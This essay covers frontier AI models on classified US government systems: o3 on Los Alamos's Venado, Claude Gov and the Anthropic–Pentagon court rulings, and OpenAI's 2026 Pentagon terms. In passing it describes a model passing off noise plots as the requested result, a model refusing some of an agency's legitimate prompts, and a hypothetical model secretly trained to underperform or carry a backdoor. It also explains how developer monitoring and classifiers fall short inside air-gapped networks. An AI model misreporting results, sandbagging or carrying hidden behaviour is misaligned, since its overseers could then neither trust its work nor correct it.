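Los Alamos National Laboratory operates the computer that runs OpenAI's model and keeps the weights in its own storage. An agency that uses Microsoft's top secret cloud is buying a service, because Microsoft operates the servers that hold the model.

Having the weights on site gives the laboratory more power over the model than a cloud customer has. Anyone with full access to the weights can copy them, train them further, remove the model's refusals, or keep running the model after a dispute with its developer. OpenAI's contract presumably forbids most of this, but OpenAI cannot enforce it by closing an account. The laboratory's administrators can stop the model at any time.

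OpenAI arranged some human oversight of nuclear security work. It promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. Those researchers may therefore know a good deal about how the laboratories use o3. However, reviewing a project provides much less oversight than monitoring each conversation, and it depends on the laboratory continuing to give the reviewers access.

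### Locked briefcases and armed guards

OpenAI brought the model weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Joshua Keating wrote the April 2026 report after visiting the laboratory in January.

An essay from the newsletter *Exponential View*, reposted by cobazpost (2026), attributes the briefcases to the air gap, because nobody can download a frontier model onto a classified system and "you have to walk it in". The air gap explains why somebody carried the weights by hand, but not the locks or the armed guards, since the weights contained no nuclear secrets when they arrived. The guards were most likely there to protect OpenAI's property.

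The dates support this reading, although the two main accounts do not quite match. According to Vox, researchers first used the system for a wide range of science, and the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network in August, three months after the delivery. If so, Venado was not yet on a classified network when the briefcases arrived. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was now running o3, but said only that the move had happened "earlier this year". It is therefore unclear how long, if at all, scientists used o3 on Venado for unclassified work.

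### One closed network, two things to protect

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and has carried out none since. It relies on computer simulations and the records of those tests to check that its ageing weapons still work. According to Vox, the model on Venado can draw on nuclear weapons data that is among the most sensitive scientific information the country holds. Like any other classified material, that data has to stay off the internet.

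The model also needs protection. A foreign government or rival company that stole o3's weights could run the model without paying for it and without OpenAI's monitoring, and could train it to stop refusing requests. At Los Alamos, OpenAI relies on the laboratory's defences to prevent such a theft.

Those defences protect both the weapons data and the weights. Because the network has no internet connection, an outside hacker has no direct route to either. A checkpoint that can stop a single page of secret text from leaving should easily notice a file as large as a frontier model. The laboratory would need its fences, guards and cleared staff even if it had never dealt with OpenAI, so the company benefits from security designed for nuclear weapons. Scientists use o3 through a chat window on their desktop computers, so most should not need to handle the weights. The main remaining danger to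 both is an insider who is allowed to handle the storage, and an air gap does little to prevent that.

The need to protect the weapons data will outlast the need to protect the weights, because weapons data can stay dangerous for decades. OpenAI has since released its GPT-5 and GPT-6 models, so a thief would gain much less from o3 today than in May 2025. If protecting the weights were the only reason for the isolation, there would be less reason for it with every new release.

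Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), a factsheet from August, proposes using the laboratory's unique weapons-test data to build "frontier-class AI models" of its own. Because a model can reproduce its training data, such a model's weights would be a nuclear secret as well as valuable software.

Fear of the model does not seem to have been a reason for moving Venado to a closed network. Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director of weapons, told Keating, "They think we're building Skynet; that's not what's going on here at all." Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of its National Security AI Office, said he had no estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe and did not think he had ever discussed the subject with colleagues. Los Alamos does study some dangers of AI, and before the Venado agreement it had worked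 with OpenAI on whether advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon. But that work was about people misusing a model, and neither organisation gave it as a reason for the move.

### What the laboratories use it for

Researchers at all three weapons laboratories can use Venado. The January announcements listed nuclear security, medicine, energy, cybersecurity and basic physics among the intended subjects. After the move, the laboratory narrowed the list to science related to national security, such as how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. Mike Lang, who directs the AI office, told Keating that AI tools might also help find a less reactive high explosive, or make weapon components cheaper and safer to manufacture.

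Venado runs a chatbot and also simulates how weapons behave. Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing, described the simulations as giving a weapon "the disease that we want" and then blowing it up 1,000 different ways. These simulations are physics calculations that don't require a language model.

Moving Venado to an isolated network cut off several open research projects, although the laboratory says it had always planned the move. The loss to open research is one reason for two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. Vox expected both in summer 2026, but the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) gave 2027 and 2028 for their full deployment. The department expects the new machines' hardware to support AI agents, so the weapons laboratories may soon run agents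 inside a closed network.

### Newer models arrived online

The only model that OpenAI and the laboratory have named as running on Venado is o3. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) mentioned "advanced reasoning models" there in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) used the same phrase the following July. The laboratory's August 2026 factsheet does not name a newer model either. OpenAI may have replaced o3 without announcing it, but each replacement would require bringing in another set of weights.

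OpenAI offered the national laboratories much more through its ordinary online services. In July 2026 it promised $4 million worth of access to Codex, its coding tool, for about 2,000 researchers at laboratories and universities. It also promised $3 million in support for two large research projects using its API, which lets other software send requests to its models. Both commitments were part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI.

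The same package included GPT-Rosalind, a model with specialised biology skills, for selected researchers, and wider access to advanced cyber capabilities for selected security staff. Biology and hacking are two of the areas where AI companies worry most about misuse. OpenAI restricted who could use these capabilities but did not mention putting them on an isolated network. It appears to be offering them over the internet, even though they are newer and riskier than the general-purpose model at Los Alamos, which is air-gapped because of the data it works on.

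### Other companies at the national laboratories

Anthropic also has a large presence at the weapons laboratories, but apparently in a different form. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise use* (2025) announced access for about 10,000 scientists and other staff. Claude for Enterprise is a business subscription that includes audit logs and controls on what each employee can access. The announcement mentioned work "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects", but did not mention installing Claude's weights on Livermore's computers.

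Anthropic may have gone further elsewhere. By August 2025 it had spent more than a year working with the NNSA on ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The two had also developed a classifier that identified harmful nuclear conversations with 96% accuracy in testing, and Anthropic had begun running it on some of Claude's traffic. In February 2026, Amodei claimed that Anthropic was the first frontier company to deploy its models at the national laboratories. Los Alamos director Thom Mason had claimed that Venado was a first, but both claims could be true because Mason was talking about OpenAI's reasoning models on a government computer of that kind.

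The day after Amodei's statement, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported. To comply with such an order, a laboratory with a subscription like Livermore's would mostly have to close accounts. A laboratory with the weights on its own machine would also have to delete them, and the developer would have to rely on the laboratory's word that it had done so.

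Google's models seem to be available at more laboratories, though the evidence is weaker. The business site Enterprise DNA's *DOE's Genesis Mission formalizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI* said that Google DeepMind provides access to its frontier models at all 17 national laboratories, but "access" usually means an online service. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) shows that many organisations want to work with the laboratories, but a collaboration agreement does not imply a transfer of weights. OpenAI's deployment on Venado is the clearest public case of a US company placing a closed model on a national laboratory's own computer.

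### Little evidence of how useful it is

The laboratory has not published figures showing how much o3 on Venado has helped its scientists. Grider said that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". That suggests scientists find the model useful, but it does not show that their research has improved. Secrecy explains why the laboratory would not publish weapons results. It explains the lack of basic usage figures less well, since the Pentagon has published how many people use GenAI.mil.

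The available numbers come from outside Venado and mostly measure participation. OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"* described a one-day trial on 28 February 2025 in which about 1,500 scientists at nine national laboratories, including Los Alamos, tried its models. The scientists asked more than 4,000 research questions and entered more than 20,000 prompts, but OpenAI did not report how many of the answers were right. In October 2024, before any model was on Venado, Los Alamos published a report on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

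Brian Spears, who directs AI work at Livermore, gave a more specific example in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a recording of a public discussion with Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science. Spears had used a model to study how burning spreads through nuclear fusion fuel. He said he got from an idea to something he could test with the laboratory's advanced simulation tools in a few hours, when it should have taken months. This was one enthusiastic user's estimate, given at an OpenAI event, and the demonstration was not on Venado.

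Spears said the model's first plots were just noise, which it presented as the result he had asked for. It corrected the problem only after he pointed it out. He called models "really terrible" at evaluating their own results. In fusion research, Spears can check a suspicious answer with an experiment. Weapons scientists can test materials and components, but they cannot set off a nuclear weapon to check a model's answer.

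## Claude Gov and what its developer cannot see or change

Anthropic built Claude Gov for national security customers, and the Defense Department has used it since March 2025. The public record on this deployment is unusually detailed because the department and the company went to court. In March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its favour on nearly every claim. In reaching that decision, Judge Rita Lin found that a developer can do almost nothing to a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems.

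Her account relies heavily on written evidence from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and from the company's chief science officer. The government did not rebut this evidence.

### Reaching the network through Palantir and Amazon

Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's software and Amazon's AWS cloud, so Anthropic did not need a classified cloud of its own. The Defense Department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Claude Gov later became available on classified networks in the same way.

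AWS, which hosted the model, also owns part of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a related case, lists AWS and Google as the only publicly held companies that own 10% or more of Anthropic's stock. AWS's stake does not let Anthropic see what happens on AWS's classified servers.

The partners were also contractual intermediaries between Anthropic and the military, and it was the partners who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for defence work. When Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later complained about Anthropic's conduct, he referred to the terms of its contract with "our Prime contractor". If a military user broke the policy, Anthropic would presumably have had to raise the matter with the partner first.

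Anthropic began dealing more directly with the government in the summer of 2025. In July the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

Refusals at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) help explain why the government wanted a separate version. In 2025 the commercial model refused some of the CDC's prompts. The court did not describe them, but a scientist's question about a dangerous pathogen can look much like an attacker's. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency. The Pentagon's lawyers later repeatedly cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the refusals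 were malicious or even negligent.

### What was left of the three protections

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it, monitoring it live and holding users to a usage policy. Only some of these safeguards apply to Claude Gov.

Training survives the move to a classified network best because its effects are in the weights. A model that Anthropic has trained to be honest with its users or to decline certain requests will keep doing so without any connection to the company. But an intelligence agency has different needs from the public, so a refusal that makes sense in a phone app may be a fault in a tool for analysing terrorist groups. Training is also a poor way to enforce rules about what a task is for, because a model receives much the same request to summarise a thousand intercepted messages whether foreign soldiers or Americans wrote them.

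Live monitoring is much less effective in Claude Gov, which has only a limited safeguard that gives prompts a risk score and records the score in a log inside the network. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the safeguard cannot block a prompt or change how the model behaves. The department or its contractor could presumably use the log to find misuse afterwards, but only if somebody there reads it and wants to act on it.

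The usage policy for defence work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations (breaking into others' computer systems). It had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

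### Why Anthropic cannot change the model or switch it off

The Pentagon's copy of Claude runs on servers that Anthropic does not control, so the company cannot read prompts or block an account. In principle, the model would keep working if Anthropic went out of business.

The company made the same point to the federal appeals court in Washington, which was hearing a separate challenge. Axios reported that the company said it had no visibility into its deployed technology, no technical way to control it, and no "kill switch".

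The model is static, like the GPT-4 that Microsoft installed for the intelligence agencies. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one, rather than send a small patch as a software company would to fix a bug.

The department and the outside cloud operators test a replacement model before it goes into use. They check its security and give it prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. It answers questions and responds to requests, and the department decides whether to approve the model.

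These tests go further than the general accreditation rules for classified clouds, which do not require examining how a model behaves. They also mean that the department controls when a model is replaced. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw in a model already on the network, it could warn the department and offer a new version, but the flawed one would keep running until the department acted.

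The customer can cut off access to Claude. After President Trump told agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude immediately, and officials at the Department of Homeland Security gave instructions to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall. The Defense Department gave itself up to 180 days to remove the company's products from its systems. Military users had probably built Claude into more of their work and would have needed a replacement.

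### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the department were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", a phrase that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required as standard in AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

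Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Michael by email that the company did not consider Claude safe for either use. He objected to the weapons use mainly because Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, he also worried that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude might gather more of it than the user intended.

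Amodei said these limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not questioning the department's operational expertise. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that the department had many other vendors, and that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or consider using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

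Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, shortly after Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to defence. He also expected Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months while the department switched to other models.

### The government's case

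Michael explained the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He first argued that Anthropic was trying to give itself "an operational veto" by using the contract to restrict military operations more tightly than the law does. A military that depends on a supplier for an important tool cannot let that supplier decide which lawful missions the tool may support.

He gave two examples. He later explained that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. That would be a serious problem for a commander with only minutes to act. Michael also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations, even though the existing terms clearly allowed it.

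He argued on technical grounds that the department cannot see everything a developer has trained a model to do. It "would be forced to operate a black box controlled by a hostile party", with possible biases or backdoors (hidden ways to control or alter the model). He believed Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war if it felt somebody had crossed its red lines. He also warned that the model could "drift" and become less reliable as Anthropic introduced new data.

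A buyer that cannot fully inspect a product has to trust the seller to act in good faith. Michael thought Anthropic had lost that trust by taking a private negotiation to the press and using it for publicity. The government's lawyers added that predicting supply chain risks is the department's area of expertise, so a judge should be very reluctant to overrule it. They also said that ending Anthropic's contracts would not be enough because Claude could still come in through subcontractors.

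Some people outside the administration agreed with parts of this. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created by a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. The legal publication Lawfare accepted that Claude raised some concerning questions about vendor reliability but thought the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

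### From interference in wartime to poisoned updates

In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter the model or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access to the deployed model was not the department's "true concern".

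They now argued that Anthropic might poison a new version before delivering it, by secretly building its own moral and policy views into the model regardless of what the contract allowed. This is a better argument because an air gap blocks commands sent to a deployed model but doesn't remove anything the developer has already put into the weights. Training is the only protection Anthropic can still apply, and it is also the only way the company could secretly influence what the military does with Claude.

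Ordinary safety training can be hard to distinguish from poisoning. Suppose Anthropic trained a new model to do deliberately poor work whenever it suspected it was helping to monitor Americans. The company might consider that a safeguard, while a commander who had been promised a model for all lawful uses would reasonably call it sabotage. The difference would depend mostly on whether Anthropic had told the customer. There was no evidence that it had done or planned anything like this.

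The new argument also undermined the government's account of the dispute. If the danger was that Anthropic might secretly change a future model, accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have removed it, because the company could have signed the contract and made the change anyway.

### Judge Lin's answer

Lin treated the fear of wartime interference as unfounded. The department had produced no evidence that Anthropic had any technical means of reaching a deployed model, and it had stopped claiming that such means existed. She thought the department could have cleared up the misunderstanding by telling Anthropic its concerns and letting the company reply before the designation.

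On poisoned updates, she pointed out that the department tests each model on the kinds of tasks it plans to use it for, and that it offered no evidence these tests would miss a vulnerability planted by Anthropic. The department had also begun auditing the Anthropic technology it already had, but did not claim to have found any wrongdoing. Because the department decides when to install a new model, concern about future versions did not justify rushing.

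Her reasoning about the tests is the weakest part of this answer. Testers can try only a limited number of prompts, and a skilled developer could train a model to misbehave in circumstances that testers would be unlikely to think of. The government could have pressed this point harder. But any supplier could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic in particular.

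Lin ruled that the law did not allow the department to act on that distrust alone. The statute in her case, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Lin read it as covering covert acts and hacks, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on particular terms.

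She was also unconvinced by Michael's examples. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The questioning of a military operation consisted of a comment by one unnamed executive to a software supplier to the department. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and before the designation, Amodei told the department that he did not object to the use.

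The government's behaviour made its fears harder to believe. Days before the designation, Hegseth had talked about forcing Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after he signed the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model.

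Hegseth also had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Lin found no sign that he had done so. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but it used one by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

Lin concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. Under her ruling, the department did not have to use Claude and could still choose another supplier by ordinary means.

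### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic won this case largely by proving how little control it had. For the same reasons, it cannot tell whether the military has respected the two restrictions it fought to keep. If an agency used Claude to compile files and risk scores on thousands of Americans, the results would stay inside the network, and Anthropic would probably learn of it only through a leak, a lawsuit or a contractor's voluntary disclosure.

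The isolation assured the department that Anthropic's staff could not read its prompts or switch off the model during an operation. To provide this assurance, Anthropic had to give up the live monitoring it relies on elsewhere to catch misuse.

Anthropic also lost much of its ability to notice when Claude goes wrong. It can look for patterns across many conversations on its commercial service and correct a fault in the next version, but on the Pentagon's systems it depends on what customers tell it. Ramasamy said that, apart from the argument over usage restrictions, Anthropic had "only ever received positive feedback" from these customers about Claude's performance. That is encouraging, but people tend to report the failures they notice, and they may not notice a convincing wrong answer.

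In the court's account, someone at Anthropic asked about a particular military use only once, when the executive commented to a software supplier. The Pentagon then cited that comment as one reason for the designation. Other developers might conclude that it is safer not to ask, even informally.

Anthropic's lack of technical control helps to explain why both sides cared so much about a few lines of contract. The contract was the company's only means of holding the department to the two limits. The department could in practice have ignored the limits without Anthropic knowing, so the talk of a veto sounds exaggerated. But a military that means to honour its contracts would still have to tell its staff not to use Claude for those purposes, and might be in breach if they did.

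There is a reasonable case for keeping a private company out of classified operations. Amodei himself wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Congress, inspectors general and the courts are supposed to watch for illegal surveillance, and they answer to the public in a way that Anthropic does not. But their staff, unlike Anthropic's, do not usually know how a particular model tends to fail. The isolation would do less harm if the department shared test results or a summary of the risk scores with the developer. OpenAI tried to keep a larger role in its agreement with the Pentagon, which it announced on the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

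### The appeals court reaches the opposite result

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to bring two cases. Lin's ruling dealt only with section 3252. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

That court was less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict. Axios reported that the two courts' early orders together kept Anthropic out of new Pentagon contracts but let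 it work with other agencies.

Anthropic's lawyers argued that Congress had written the law to stop deliberate sabotage by hostile actors, and that the department had failed to consider narrower steps, including operational controls on how it used Claude. They did not dispute the department's right to choose its suppliers.

At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges seemed more concerned about the technology itself than about who could access it. Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and might not work as the government wanted. An air gap does not address either problem. But neither problem is specific to Anthropic, and the department was installing other companies' models on the same kind of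 network.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote for himself and Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems, or in its contractors' work on them, posed a national security risk covered by the law. The majority also rejected the free speech claim. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the designation resulted from the contract terms Anthropic refused, not from what it said.

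The two laws use different words, which partly explains how two courts could disagree about the same company. The 2018 law covers people who sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. To "deny" the use of a system could simply mean declining to allow it. In the majority's view, Anthropic's actions mattered regardless of whether it had a bad motive. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so it had reasons to dislike the result.

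On this reading, a restriction written openly into a contract can count as a supply chain risk even if the developer cannot reach the deployed model inside the network to enforce it. Henderson objected that the majority treated any contractor "willing and able" to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable as certain to be a manipulator. She thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception.

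Anthropic could not enforce its limits through the model, but it could go to court over a breach or refuse to supply the next version. Refusing might matter a good deal over time, because a static model falls further behind with every new release. But it would not turn off the model the department already had, and the department can prepare for a refusal by buying from several companies.

The ruling against Anthropic supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's decision in Anthropic's favor on the separate designation under section 3252 still stands.

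On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026) criticised the panel in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

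## OpenAI's 2026 agreement and safeguards inside a classified network

On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the Defense Department's classified network. It published its account of the terms the next day and added to them on 2 March. OpenAI said it would be able to check, inside the network, whether the military was respecting its limits, which Anthropic could not do.

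OpenAI already had a July 2025 prototype contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. On 9 February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform. Ten days later, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems. Axios was probably describing what the military was using in practice, because Microsoft had by then had approval for a year to offer OpenAI's models on its secret cloud.

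### The red lines and the contract

*Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) names three red lines. The department may not use OpenAI's technology to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Anthropic had insisted on limits similar to the first two.

OpenAI said it would enforce these limits by technical means as well as by contract. It would deploy its models only in the cloud and keep "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters, classifiers and monitoring that a developer runs around a model. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work alongside the government. The company also said it would not supply models without safety training.

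The contract language OpenAI published is looser than the red lines. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially what Anthropic had refused. The ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explained that the policy OpenAI cites, DoD Directive 3000.09, prohibits neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has called "appropriate" a flexible term, according to *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten whose writers had consulted an expert in national security law.

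Hegseth could also rewrite the directive. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules on surveillance and weapons as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the contract's limits. The published text supports this only in part. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing AI in weapons, but the sentence about human control refers to department policy without a date. The expert consulted for the guest post was very skeptical that the limits would stay the same if the law changed.

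The surveillance clause changed within days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but US agencies can lawfully buy large amounts of data about Americans from private companies. OpenAI's national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, said the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyse such data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) showed that this was wrong, citing a declassified 2022 government report on such purchases. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the hasty deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

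The amendment of 2 March prohibits "deliberate" tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with purchased data, which closes much of the gap. Critics objected to the words "deliberate" and "intentionally" because intelligence agencies have long argued that they may keep Americans' data if they collect it incidentally while targeting foreigners. Under the government's reading, an analyst could then run a model over that data without deliberately monitoring any American.

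OpenAI also announced that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. It said the department had "affirmed" this, but the new contract language it quoted does not include the restriction. Brad Carson, a former Army under secretary, told The Intercept that he did not believe the provision was in the contract. Carson is not neutral, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said that a real restriction of this kind would be in the contract, not in a tweet. Even if the contract does include the restriction, it covers only this agreement, and intelligence agencies could already use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's top secret cloud.

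### Does the model have to be on the weapon?

OpenAI's main technical argument about weapons is that a fully autonomous weapon would need edge deployment, which means running the model on equipment in the field, such as a drone. A weapon that depends on a distant data centre stops working properly when the enemy jams its connection. OpenAI therefore concluded that a cloud-only agreement "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons".

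The conclusion does not follow. As the Astral Codex Ten post pointed out, a model in the cloud could steer an armed drone just as a human pilot can fly one from another continent. The model would need a feed from the drone's sensors and a way to send commands back. An air gap does not prevent either, because many of the military's own systems are probably on the same classified network.

The model would not need to do all the flying either. *Transformer* described drones of the kind used in Ukraine, in which a small vision program on a cheap onboard computer judges whether something is a target and everything else happens in the cloud. A frontier model could choose the targets and plan the attack, then leave the last few seconds to the onboard program. *The Verge*, which *Transformer* quoted, made a similar point about the many decisions that come before a strike.

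A cloud-only rule excludes drones that rely on an onboard frontier model to keep choosing targets after losing their connection. That could matter a lot in a war with heavy jamming. But the largest models would probably not fit on a small drone, so the department may not be giving up much at present.

The distinction between cloud and edge is also unclear. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considered a cloud-only arrangement and rejected it as inadequate, partly because drones in combat can connect to data centres through networked systems. A Pentagon cloud programme is moving computing power closer to the fighting. A server at a forward base might count as cloud under the contract even if it served nearby drones.

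Parameter reported in February that OpenAI had joined a $100 million Pentagon programme on drone swarms, to develop software that turns spoken commands into digital instructions. A person would still give the commands, so this is not a fully autonomous weapon, but a model running in a data centre could translate them.

The stronger argument for cloud-only deployment is that it keeps the model on servers where OpenAI can add safeguards. How much this helps depends on what OpenAI can see and do on those servers.

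### Checking compliance on someone else's network

OpenAI wrote that its deployment would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", including by running and updating classifiers. This is a strong claim, because OpenAI does not own the network. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* noted that Amodei told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. If OpenAI's claim is right, the company should be able to answer such a question about its own models.

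To do so, somebody at OpenAI would have to see how people are using the model. Because the records stay inside the classified network, OpenAI's cleared employees would need accounts there, the department's permission to read the logs, and a demonstrated need to know about the operations involved. A small team could not read everything that thousands of users type, so it would need classifiers to pick out suspicious conversations.

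OpenAI promised that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop" but did not say what they would be able to read. The contract papers confirm only that some OpenAI staff will be present. An amendment dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, allows OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and to join combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. Under that clause, their job is to help government employees install and use the system. An engineer whom a commander relies on to make the software work is poorly placed to also act as an inspector.

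Updating the classifiers would be slower than on the public service. Each new version would have to enter the network by controlled transfer, and the department would probably want to test it first, as it does with new versions of Claude. The best examples for improving a classifier would be real conversations in which it failed, but those are classified. OpenAI's cleared staff would have to improve it inside the network or write unclassified imitations of those conversations to use outside it.

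OpenAI has not explained publicly what happens when one of its classifiers blocks a lawful request. It says that it keeps full control of its safety stack, but the contract allows all lawful uses. *Transformer* reported that Altman told employees the company does "not get to make operational decisions". *The Intercept*, citing CNBC, reported that he said Hegseth would have the final authority. A source quoted in *The Verge* said that the classifiers would not be allowed to block an action that the government considered legal.

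The White House memorandum of June made this harder, because it told agencies to rule out vendor interference that the government had not approved. A block might be acceptable if the department had already approved the safety stack, but one that OpenAI added later, over the department's objection, would be much harder to defend.

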